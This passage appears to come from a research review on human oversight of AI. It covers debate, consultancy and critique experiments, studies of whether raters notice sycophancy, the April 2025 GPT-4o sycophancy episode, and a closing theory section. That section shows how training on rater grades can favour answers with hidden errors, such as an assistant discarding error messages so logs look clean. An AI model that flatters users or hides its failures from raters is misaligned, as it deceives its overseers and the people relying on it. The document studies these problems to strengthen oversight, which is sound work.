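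A person who answers the questions they know and takes the model's answer on the rest can score higher than either would alone, without anyone evaluating an argument. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, and the model is right on 60% of the questions the person knows and 60% of the others. Alone, the person scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 47.5%. Together they score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72%. The advantage over the model alone disappears once the model knows everything the person knows.

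The evidence for this explanation is indirect. On factual exam questions, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If cross-examination had produced the gains, we might expect longer conversations to end better. But people also talk longer about harder questions, which they are more likely to get wrong anyway. On reading-comprehension questions, the number of messages made no difference. People had only five minutes for a long story, so they could rarely have known the answer themselves, and the simpler explanation doesn't account for their success.

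Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment with questions that few participants could answer alone, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Each of 192 people answered four two-option questions, chatted with GPT-3.5 about each one and answered again. They knew that the model was usually right, and it had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Half of the participants also got an argument from the model for each option.

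People were right 55% of the time on their own, 69% after chatting, and 73% after chatting with both arguments available. Always accepting the model's original answer would have scored 75%.

The two arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall. They did improve it on questions that the model had got wrong (p < 0.001), although the researchers had not planned that analysis. If the arguments had no effect when the model was right, the overall gap of four points corresponds to about 16 points on the questions it got wrong. The two-sided explanations of Palod and colleagues also made people accept fewer wrong answers, while the opposing outputs in the study by Jain and colleagues had no clear effect.

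Seeing both arguments seems to have made people more cautious. For someone who began undecided, the average shift would have raised confidence in the model's answer to about 74% with the arguments and 83% without them. Since the model was usually right, this caution made people's probabilities slightly less accurate overall.

People correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong. In 40 of these cases, they had got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both. In another 20, the model had supported the right answer during the chat. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a model whose mistakes are consistent with one another.

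In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people much more time and access to the web. They hired 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers read GPT-4's answer and argument, then spent about 20 minutes on online research. Half of them also received questions from GPT-4 to guide the research. The freelancers were right 73% of the time with this guidance and 74% without it, while GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, and the best two scored higher than all 106 freelancers.

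After the research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This still happened in a second wave, which paid $15 for each correct answer. The researchers attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. One participant found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right.

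That inference is reasonable if research usually exposes wrong answers, but here it often didn't. Experts judged only 39% of the research questions that GPT-4 suggested for its own wrong answers likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A rater who doesn't know how hard an error would be to find can't tell how strongly an unsuccessful search supports the answer.

### Raters who begin with a wrong belief

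Carro and colleagues tested whether debate can correct people who start out wrong. They collected 507 human judgements about scientific and technical developments, such as quantum computers and images of black holes. Participants first chose between a true and a false statement about the general topic. The researchers removed some responses where necessary to keep the groups roughly balanced between people who chose correctly and people who did not. Participants then chose between two statements on a more specific point, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant.

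Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Of the 92 people who answered a question before and after reading a debate, 19 switched to the right answer and 4 switched away from it. With consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, as 16 people switched to the right answer and 18 switched away from it. Yet average confidence rose more with consultancy, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, than with debate, from 58 to 68.

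The final figure of 57.6% is low, since guessing would give 50%. In the terms used for other displays, it corresponds to a discrimination of about 15 points. The low starting point also makes the gain look larger than it probably is. Two further groups read debates and answered again before discussing them with others. Across all three groups, 324 people improved from 48.5% to 58.6%, which is unlikely to be due to chance with that many people.

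The comparison with consultancy is less secure. The paper tests each method against people's earlier answers but does not report a test of debate directly against consultancy for human raters. People who questioned the consultant also earned less per hour than those who read debates (£11.48 against £16.93), so they may have tried less hard.

Most of the gain in the main debate group came from people with the wrong general belief, whose accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy among those with the right belief rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Raters in a real project would not be evenly split between the two beliefs, so the average gain would depend on how many of them started out wrong.

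*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) tested a subject on which people held stronger opinions, COVID-19. In the study, 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics judged whether claims about it were true. GPT-4o argued either both sides (debate) or one side (consultancy), and participants could ask it questions between rounds. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged (61.4% before, 60.0% after).

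The paper's abstract reports improvements of 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 for sceptics, which are the differences between debate and consultancy at the end of the session. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The difference was larger for people with mainstream views because consultancy lowered their accuracy from 63.4% to 56.0%. Consultancy raised sceptics' accuracy from 59.3% to 64.3%, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant for them.

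### Why the results conflict

Rahman et al. and Carro et al. concluded that opposing arguments help people judge, while Recchia et al. found no overall benefit. The table shows accuracy in the three studies and the score a person would get by always accepting what the AI argued for or answered.

| Study and display | Before | After | Always following the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues: debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
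| Carro and colleagues: consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | about 50% |
| Rahman and colleagues: debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | – |
| Rahman and colleagues: consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% | 49% |
| Recchia and colleagues: chat with the model | 55% | 69% | 75% |
| Recchia and colleagues: chat and both arguments | 55% | 73% | 75% |

The 55% in the last two rows is the average for both groups together.

Much of the conflict comes from the choice of comparison. In the COVID-19 study, the consultant was wrong about half the time by design. The paper's figures imply that people sided with it 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong. In the chat experiment with GPT-3.5, people sided with the AI about 82% and 62% of the time. People in the two studies were about equally good at telling right from wrong, since both groups sided with the AI roughly 20 points more often when it was right.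 Their accuracy was 60% in the COVID-19 study and 71% in the chat experiment (both chat groups combined), mainly because the consultant was wrong half the time and GPT-3.5 a quarter of the time.

With debate, the rater always sees both sides, so accuracy need not depend on how often the model is right. If the rates from the COVID-19 study held everywhere, debate would be the most accurate method as long as the model was right less than about 70% of the time. If the model were right more often than that, accepting every answer would be more accurate than either debate or consultancy. A developer will therefore find that debate has a clear advantage over consultancy when the consultant is wrong half the time, but no advantage over accepting every answer from a good model.

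But accepting every answer catches no errors. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right. At the same rates, raters who saw a debate would catch 70 of the 100 wrong answers and reject about 269 right ones. Raters who heard only the model's side would catch 37 and reject about 145. Debate would therefore catch 33 more errors but reject 124 more right answers, which is worthwhile if a missed error does at least about 3.8 times as much harm as a wrong rejection. This calculation assumes that raters would behave the same way with a consultant they knew to be reliable, but they would probably side with it more often.

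The results also depend on what information the debaters have that the rater lacks. In the experiments with hidden stories, debaters could quote passages that the judge had no other way to see. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o reference sources to cite, so their raters also received outside evidence through the arguments. The model in the chat experiment had only what it had learned in training, and when it was wrong, its argument for the right answer could be wrong too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied AI judges. According to Carro and colleagues, it found that debate helped only when the debaters could classify answers better than the judge could.

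People also spent different amounts of time. They took about 7 minutes per question in the chat experiment and about 11 minutes per session in the COVID-19 study. Carro and colleagues limited each debate to about 600 words. Even after 20 minutes of research, people in the freelancer experiment did only as well as the model. None of the three studies varied time by itself, so its effect is hard to separate from the effects of the questions and the participants.

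### Several raters judging together

Most debate experiments use one judge, but developers often collect several grades for the same item. In their analysis, Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three, whose members never met, and took each group's majority answer. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after. With votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after. The weighted vote was right in only two more groups than the plain majority after the debate, so its advantage could easily be luck.

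Simple arithmetic accounts for the benefit of voting. If three people judge independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³.

After the debates, individuals were right 58.6% of the time. From that, the formula predicts 62.8% accuracy for a majority vote, close to the observed 62.5%. By the same formula, when individuals are right less than half the time, a majority vote is even less accurate than they are, so voting cannot replace a good display.

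People's mistakes are often not independent. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, individual raters without help were right 75.1% of the time, and majority votes, with an average of five or six ratings per sentence, were right 80.6% of the time. If five raters of that accuracy had made independent mistakes, their majority would have been right about 90% of the time. Many raters evidently made the same mistake on some sentences, and adding more raters does little to correct such errors.

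Discussion did not improve on voting. Carro and colleagues had small groups talk for 3 to 10 minutes after reading a debate, and accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. In another condition, each person discussed the debate with two AI models, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the change was not significant. After both kinds of discussion, people were much more confident than they had been before the debate. A developer with several raters can therefore save money by collecting their grades separately.

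### Critiques of a finished answer

A critique only has to describe what is wrong with a piece of work, so it can be used on essays and computer programs, which may not have the rival answer that debate requires. Saunders and colleagues trained models to criticise summaries, and people who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested CriticGPT, a model trained to find bugs in code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People who worked with it caught about as many real bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. Jain and colleagues wrote that the combination of person and AI did not exceed the AI's own performance.

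If a rater cannot judge an answer even with a critique, a critique of that critique might help. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested this idea with 32 graduates, most of them experienced annotators. The graduates first answered exam questions alone. At the next stage, they compared two solutions to a question and gave their own answer. At the stage after that, they saw two such comparisons as well as the solutions.

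When other people had written all the material, accuracy rose at each stage, from 66.3% to 82.5% to 90.6% on school mathematics. But a person at the last stage builds on the work of four others. When Wen and colleagues allowed for this by taking majority votes at the earlier stages, accuracy at the last stage was only 0 to 4 percentage points higher than at the stage before it, across five kinds of question.

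The researchers then had AI models write the solutions and critiques for harder questions. The table shows the graduates' accuracy, with the AI's own accuracy on the newest material in brackets.

| Questions and model | Alone | With AI solutions | With AI critiques added | With critiques of critiques added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.8% | 53.1% (46.1%) | 56.3% (47.7%) | 54.7% (50.8%) |
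| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8% | 68.8% (63.3%) | 70.3% (61.7%) | 65.6% (64.1%) |
| English, smaller model | 34.4% | 59.4% (52.3%) | 67.2% (61.7%) | 64.1% (64.8%) |

Most of the improvement over working alone came from seeing the AI's solutions. Adding critiques raised accuracy by another 2 to 8 points, and adding critiques of those critiques lowered it in all three rows. The graduates were usually more accurate than the AI material they read, which they could not have done by simply deferring to it. However, each human percentage appears to come from only 64 questions, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. The experiment gives more support for showing one round of critiques than for adding further rounds.

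Experienced reviewers have mixed views of AI critiques. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at AAAI-26, an AI conference, in which an AI reviewed the submitted papers alongside people. Of the committee members who responded to a survey, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found problems a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching, but 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. The survey collected opinions and did not test whether the problems were real.

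*EduPanel* (2026) tests more directly whether people notice when an AI's assessment is wrong. Researchers planted errors in some of an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos, and experts checked the assessments. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They caught 29% of errors that moved a score by two points and 55% of those that moved it by four. They rarely changed their own ratings after seeing the AI's, which protected them from most of its mistakes but also meant they made little use of its correct assessments.

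## Evidence on whether raters notice sycophancy

Sycophancy makes an answer depend on what the user thinks, and a rater who sees only one answer doesn't see how the model would have answered somebody else. A rater can learn from an AI critique that a solution to the ball problem uses the formula for a hollow shell, but a critique can't easily show that the model answered 4.1 because the student had already mentioned getting 4.1.

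### Why one reply is often not enough

Suppose a user asks for feedback on an essay in favour of banning cars from city centres. The main argument depends on a statistic with no source. The user first submits the essay as "my essay", then submits it in a new conversation as "a stranger's essay". The replies here are invented.

| Submitted as | Reply |
|---|---|
| "My essay" | "This is a persuasive and well-organised essay. You might add a source for the figure in the second paragraph." |
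| "A stranger's essay" | "The essay is well organised, but its central claim depends on a figure with no source, so it isn't persuasive yet." |

A rater who saw only the first reply would have little reason to object, since it is polite and mentions the missing source. Comparing the two replies shows that the AI treated this flaw as serious in the second but as an optional improvement in the first, where the user claimed to have written the essay.

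The usual side-by-side display shows different models' replies to the same prompt, which can mislead raters about which model is more sycophantic. Suppose model A gives an essay 8 out of 10 whoever wrote it, while model B gives it 7 when the user wrote it and 5 when a stranger did. On the prompt "my essay", A looks more sycophantic, but only B scores the essay higher because it is the user's. A paired display, which shows one model's replies to both versions of the prompt, would reveal this but has another weakness. If the essay deserves a 5, model A overpraises everyone, and its two identical replies would not show that. Some differences between paired replies are also harmless, because a considerate reviewer may word the same criticism more gently for the author.

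Researchers already test models by asking for feedback on the same work with and without a remark from the user, such as "I wrote the poem". Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) did this with five AI assistants in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, using arguments, poems and mathematical solutions. Naveed and Fain (2026) repeated the test with GPT-5.4-mini in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. Excluding ties, the feedback was more positive with the remark than without it in 94.7% of comparisons when the user said they liked the work, 79.5% when they said they wrote it, 45.6% when they said they didn't write it, and 2.2% when they said they disliked it. If the remark had no effect, the figure would be about 50%.

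Comparing feedback on a single essay, with and without the user claiming to have written it, gives only weak evidence of sycophancy, because a model's feedback varies from one run to the next. Even an unbiased model would give warmer feedback to the claimed version in about half of untied pairs. A model that does so 80% of the time is only 1.6 times as likely as an unbiased one to produce that result in a single pair, but about seven times as likely to produce it for eight essays out of ten.

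In both studies, an AI judge compared the replies. No controlled experiment appears to have shown such pairs to human raters and measured whether they noticed more sycophancy.

The closest test of how much a single reply reveals about sycophancy also used AI. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models whether everyday choices, such as cleaning up after pets, were good or bad. They asked each neutral question 30 times and kept the topics on which a model gave the same verdict at least 80% of the time. Then they asked again in new conversations, with the user stating a preference opposite to the model's verdict without arguing for it. Depending on the model, 5% to 56% of the new replies switched to the user's side.

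Jiang and colleagues then tested whether software could pick out the switched replies from their text alone. Two small AI judges had AUROCs of 59.0% and 53.6%, where 50% is chance, and the best specially trained detector averaged 70.1%. The task was harder than a rater's, because the detectors didn't see the question and the researchers had told the models writing the replies not to mention the user's preference. But even a rater who sees the question can tell only that the reply agrees with the user, and the model might have given everyone the same answer.

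### Asking raters about sycophancy directly

Readers can recognise obvious sycophancy in a single reply when asked about it. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026), 1,003 people read about conflicts at work or in private life and rated AI replies at five levels, from critical to effusively flattering. Participants rated six statements, including "This AI assistant over-validated my perspective." Another statement required them to guess from a single reply whether the assistant would have agreed even if they were clearly in the wrong.

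In Yu and Rau's study, perceived sycophancy rose with each level, most sharply between mild support and strong approval. The study's design made this result more likely. An AI wrote the replies to match the five levels, and experts checked beforehand that readers could tell the levels apart. The paper's statistics also imply that each person rated ten replies covering all five levels, and so could compare them.

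Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, gave each reader only one conversation between a chatbot and somebody else. Their scale has eight items in three groups:

- **Uncritical agreement** covers whether the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint, disagreed with it or questioned the user's assumptions.
- **Obsequiousness** covers excessive flattery, eagerness to please and trying to get into the user's good graces.
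- **Excitement** covers enthusiasm about the conversation and about engaging with the user.

In one study of 291 people, conversations with a chatbot instructed to agree and flatter averaged 4.09 out of 5 for sycophancy, and those with a chatbot instructed to challenge the user averaged 2.70. In a second study of 295 people, the averages were 3.94 and 2.92. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random reader of a sycophantic conversation would give a higher score than a random reader of a challenging one about 95% of the time in the first study and 87% in the second. These readers had no second conversation to compare, so a few well-chosen questions can apparently greatly help people recognize sycophancy. But both studies compared flattery with open disagreement, which are easier to tell apart than the two replies about the essay.

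The scale also shows which parts of sycophancy are related to trust in a chatbot. Readers who saw more obsequiousness trusted it less (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34 in the two studies), and those who saw more excitement trusted it more (0.24 and 0.25). Uncritical agreement had almost no relation to trust (−0.01 and 0.02) or to the perceived quality of the information (−0.08 and 0.00). A model that stopped complimenting users but still agreed with everything would therefore probably lose little approval from raters who give only an overall grade.

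These readers were judging flattery aimed at someone else. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) cites earlier studies in which people rated computers more highly for flattering them, even when they recognised the flattery was insincere. A developer therefore needs to ask raters about sycophancy separately from the overall grade.

The Social Sycophancy Scale doesn't measure whether the agreement was deserved. If a student correctly answers 4.4 to the ball problem and the model confirms it, the model gets a high score for supporting the student's viewpoint. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rubric meant to separate deserved agreement from sycophancy. A reply counts as sycophantic only if the user expressed a view or hoped-for answer, the reply moved towards it, and the reply became less sound as a result, for example by leaving out a necessary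 correction.

In one example, a user complains that an advisor is overreacting and asks for confirmation that a paper's introduction is clear enough for a top conference. The example gives two friendly replies. The one that counts as sycophantic agrees that the advisor is probably too cautious and advises against much revision. The other mentions strengths but suggests checking how well the introduction motivates the problem.

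Three annotators applied the rubric to 48 items. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.67 for the final verdict, where 1 is perfect. They agreed least on whether the user had expressed a view at all (0.46), perhaps because the rubric also counts implied views. The pilot measured consistency between annotators, so it doesn't show that their verdicts were correct. Annotators who see a single reply also have to infer that the model shifted its answer towards the user's view from the fact that the reply agrees with the user. A second reply to a neutral version of the question would let them check.

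### What people approve of in their own conversations

Most chatbot users are never asked about sycophancy. They give a general rating or keep using the chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. The AI was instructed to treat the user's actions as justified in one version and as unjustified in the other. Another 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict described in writing and read one AI reply.

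In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic AI 6% to 9% more, depending on the kind of trust, and were 13% more willing to use it again. In written comments, people described the sycophantic and non-sycophantic versions as objective or fair about equally often, so evidently many of them mistook agreement for impartiality.

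The comparison is more extreme than the word "sycophantic" suggests, because the other AI was instructed to take the opposite side. In the live experiment, neither AI judged the conflict on its merits, and nobody established who was right. The result shows that people prefer an AI that defends them to one that blames them, but not whether they prefer a flattering AI to a fair one.

Naveed and Fain tested versions of a model with different degrees of sycophancy. The default version had no special instructions. The others were instructed to adopt an objective persona, which put accuracy before agreement, or a soft or hard sycophantic persona. In a separate automatic test, a simulated user kept pushing for wrong answers, and the researchers measured how often each version still ended with the right one. The objective persona did so 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6%, the soft sycophantic persona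 44.7% and the hard one 8.7%.

Then 200 people each used one of the four versions to discuss policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. On five-point scales, they rated the objective persona lower than the default by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. Neither sycophantic persona's ratings differed significantly from the default's. The ratings therefore did not help identify a model that abandoned nearly all its correct answers under pressure.

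Participants could not see that weakness because the policy questions had no agreed right answers. The personas differed in both tone and how much they agreed, so people may have disliked how the objective persona expressed disagreement. The objective persona also had no obvious practical benefit in a second study, in which 198 people used the same four versions to get feedback on emails they had written. They added about 15 words per email with the objective persona, compared with 9 with the default, but an AI grader found no significant difference in final quality.

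Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, compared two similarly friendly chatbots and got a different result. Twenty-four students new to machine learning used both to find faults in training code. One chatbot supported their misconceptions and the other corrected them. The students rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% noticed no difference. Yet with the sycophantic chatbot, they more often followed bad advice, corrected fewer of their misconceptions and did worse on the task. Polite correction apparently didn't lower the students' ratings, although a study of 24 people could easily miss a moderate difference.

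Using both chatbots wasn't enough for the students to identify the sycophantic one, perhaps because they used each one on different code and so never saw both respond to the same mistake, as they would have in a side-by-side display. People can notice different degrees of agreement even when the tone is the same. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), participants' impressions confirmed that the versions differed as intended, although all had the same instructions on tone.

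People can like a model less when it is more sycophantic. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people made decisions about matters such as investments and charitable giving. Before some decisions, they chatted with either an ordinary model or one instructed to be more sycophantic. Participants found the more sycophantic model less useful and less enjoyable. Even the ordinary model favored the user's initial leaning, giving 63% more arguments for it than against it.

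Conlon and Schwardmann could measure this slant because they had thousands of conversations with people who leaned in opposite directions. The ordinary model was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when it supported the user's leaning than when it opposed it, and the more sycophantic model was 59 points more likely. No participant could have calculated these figures, because each saw only the arguments the model made to them.

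The studies look contradictory until their comparisons are set side by side.

| Study | Less agreeable version | More agreeable version | Which people rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Blames the user | Defends the user | More agreeable |
| Naveed and Fain | Puts accuracy first | Default model | More agreeable |
| Naveed and Fain | Default model | Openly sycophantic | No clear difference |
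| Conlon and Schwardmann | Default model | Instructed to be more sycophantic | Less agreeable |
| Bo and colleagues | Corrects mistakes politely | Supports mistakes | No clear difference |

Approval seems to rise as a model moves from criticism to mild support, then level off or fall. Yu and Rau found this pattern within a single experiment, where trust and perceived competence peaked at neutral or mildly supportive replies. Today's default models may already be near the peak. If so, a model that flatters absurdly will get low general ratings, but an ordinary, agreeable model will still get higher ratings than a more accurate one.

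### What existing grades reward

Developers can also look for sycophancy in grades they have already collected. Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 pairs of replies from a public dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful reply. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs, then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the choice. The crowdworkers favoured truthful replies, but matching the user's views was also consistently among the best predictors of which reply they chose. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

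That analysis didn't separate deserved agreement from undeserved. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) made this distinction for three datasets. An AI grader labelled the user's claims as valid, invalid, contested and so on, then scored how strongly each reply supported them. The researchers had checked the grader on 299 examples, where it matched the majority of three people 92% of the time.

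The table shows how often the preferred reply was more supportive than its rival, minus how often it was less supportive, in percentage points.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or personal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or personal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

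Sharma and colleagues used the HH-RLHF dataset, and Chatbot Arena was later renamed LMArena. Community Alignment collected choices from people in five countries to study differences in values. In many pairs, both replies were equally supportive. When they differed, people chose the more supportive one 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. This fits much of the data and weakens the idea that raters simply like flattery. But the largest figure in the table is for Chatbot Arena users whose moral or personal claims were invalid, where a model should resist. The preference for agreement in Chatbot Arena also grew with the stakes, from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones.

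A likely reason is that Chatbot Arena visitors have a personal stake, because they vote on replies to their own prompts. But the datasets also differ in their models, topics and instructions, so the comparison can't isolate the rater's role. No one asked these raters to look for sycophancy, so their choices show what they rewarded but not whether they noticed it.

Sharma and colleagues also tested raters who had no stake in the conversation. They collected 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they had a model write two replies to a user who believed it. One reply convincingly agreed with the user, and the other explained why the belief was wrong. Crowdworkers without internet access chose between them. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions.

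Here the side-by-side display worked partly because one reply was truthful and explained the mistake to the rater. If a developer draws both replies from the same sycophantic model, both may agree with the user, leaving the rater no correction to choose.

### How users catch it themselves

Some users devise their own tests for sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) covers 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Many users recognised sycophancy from stock praise at the start of a reply. Others tested the model with ideas they knew to be bad. One startup founder proposed weak business plans and reported that ChatGPT supported all of them.

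Users also gave the same prompt to other chatbots, or compared older and newer versions of ChatGPT. Some noticed that the model changed its position when they reworded a question, and some pretended to be another person to see whether its opinion changed. This last method is similar to the paired display for the essay.

These accounts show that people can think of the right comparison without training, but they don't show how often it leads them to the correct conclusion. People who never noticed sycophancy had no reason to post about it, and nobody checked the claims of people who did post. A model can also contradict itself because its answers vary randomly, and a user may mistake this for sycophancy.

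### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it was too sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what users and testers saw before the release.

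The update added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users who press these buttons are judging a single reply in their own conversation, and they cannot indicate whether a thumbs-up was for accuracy, kindness or agreement. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the problem worse.

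Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to different versions of a product. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage suggested that people liked the new model. The results of OpenAI's automatic tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

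Expert testers instead spent significant time interacting with the model and judged whether its behaviour seemed right, drawing on their knowledge of OpenAI's written rules for its models. Some reported that the model felt slightly off. But they had no specific instruction to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI trusted the positive results from users and released the update.

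The users' approval was to be expected from the experiments on general ratings, and collecting more thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings or running a larger A/B test would probably have given the same result. The testers' doubts were justified, but OpenAI doesn't say how many testers had them, or how often testers had similar doubts about updates that caused no trouble. Without that false-alarm rate, the episode isn't enough to judge how reliable expert impressions are. It does show that people can sense a problem without being able to name it, and asking the testers directly about sycophancy might have turned their unease into a specific finding.

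OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and block releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let some users volunteer to try new models early and give direct feedback.

### Which displays researchers have tested

Human studies of sycophancy cover only a few of the displays that a developer might use.

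| Display | Evidence from people |
|---|---|
| One reply or conversation with questions about sycophancy | Readers recognised clear cases |
| One conversation with general ratings | People often rewarded agreement or failed to mark it down |
| Two chatbots used in turn on different tasks | Most people noticed no difference |
| An agreeing reply beside a correction | Raters usually chose the correction, less reliably on hard topics |
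| A rubric for undeserved agreement | Annotators agreed fairly well, but nobody measured their accuracy |
| The same content under two framings | Users' own accounts, but apparently no controlled test |
| Reasoning trace, confidence score, source evidence, debate or critique | Apparently no test of whether they help people notice sycophancy |

The last row covers most of the displays that researchers have tested for accuracy. Source evidence should help when a model agrees with a false factual claim, because the rater can look up the fact. It should help much less when a model overpraises an essay. A confidence score might mislead raters, since a model can assign high confidence to an answer that it would not have given another user.

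Researchers could test the paired display on existing material, using the method of Jiang and colleagues to identify which replies switched to the user's side. One group of raters could see the user's question and the reply, while another also saw the model's reply to the neutral question. Comparing how accurately each group identified the switched replies would show whether the second reply helped. That test might be too easy, because a change from "good" to "bad" is obvious once both replies are on the screen. Essay feedback would be a harder test, because the replies may differ only in emphasis. Experts would first have to decide which differences were sycophantic and which were merely polite.

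## Theory and experiments on models trained on raters' grades

A display that helps raters catch wrong answers or flattery during a test may stop helping once a developer trains a model on the raters' grades. If raters overlook one kind of mistake more often than another, answers with that mistake get better grades, and the trained model will produce more of them.

Suppose that half of a model's wrong answers contain an obvious error and half contain a hidden one, and that raters accept 20% of the answers with an obvious error and 80% of those with a hidden error. Their false-acceptance rate in a test on these answers is then 50%. If training shifts the mixture until 90% of the wrong answers have a hidden error, the rate rises to 74%, even though the raters are as careful as before and see the same display. In the ball problem, the model might learn to skip the line with ⅔ and state only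 the resulting energy of rotation.

To measure rater manipulability, researchers therefore have to compare a model before and after training. A rise in approval isn't enough, because better answers also earn more approval. If a share c of the trained model's answers are right, and raters accept right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, then

expected approval = c × correct-acceptance rate + (1 − c) × false-acceptance rate.

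Any approval beyond that is unearned.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what training does when raters can't see everything the model did. In their main example, an assistant installs software and the rater sees only a log. The assistant can discard a command's error messages, so when the log shows no errors, the rater can't tell whether everything went well.

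In their theory, what actually happened, s, has a true value G(s), which they call the return. The rater sees only an observation, o, which is whatever the display shows. From it the rater forms a belief, B(s′ | o), the probability that s′ is what happened. The return that the rater assigns is the average true return of all the possibilities, weighted by that belief:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) × G(s′)

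Lang and colleagues assume that raters compare outputs by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the returns they assign. The reward model then learns these assigned returns, G_obs, instead of the true returns, G. A policy, which is a model's way of behaving, has a true score J, the average of G over everything it does. Training raises the policy's apparent score J_obs, the average of G_obs.

The rater can err in two directions:

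overestimation error = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation error = max(0, G − G_obs)

With E⁺ and E⁻ for the averages of these errors over everything a policy does,

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

In a hypothetical example, a successful installation is worth 1 and a failed one 0. Policy A succeeds 60% of the time and prints a full log, so raters see every success and every failure. Its true and apparent scores are both 0.60. Policy B succeeds only 50% of the time but discards all its messages, so raters always see a blank log. They believe 80% of blank logs come from successful installations, so they score each one 0.80. Training therefore favours B, although it fails more often.

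For the half of B's installations that failed, the raters' figure is 0.80 too high, so the average overestimation error is 0.40. For the half that succeeded, it is 0.20 too low, so the average underestimation error is 0.10. The formula then gives B an apparent score of 0.50 + 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.80. This is 0.20 higher than A's apparent score, although B's true score is 0.10 lower than A's.

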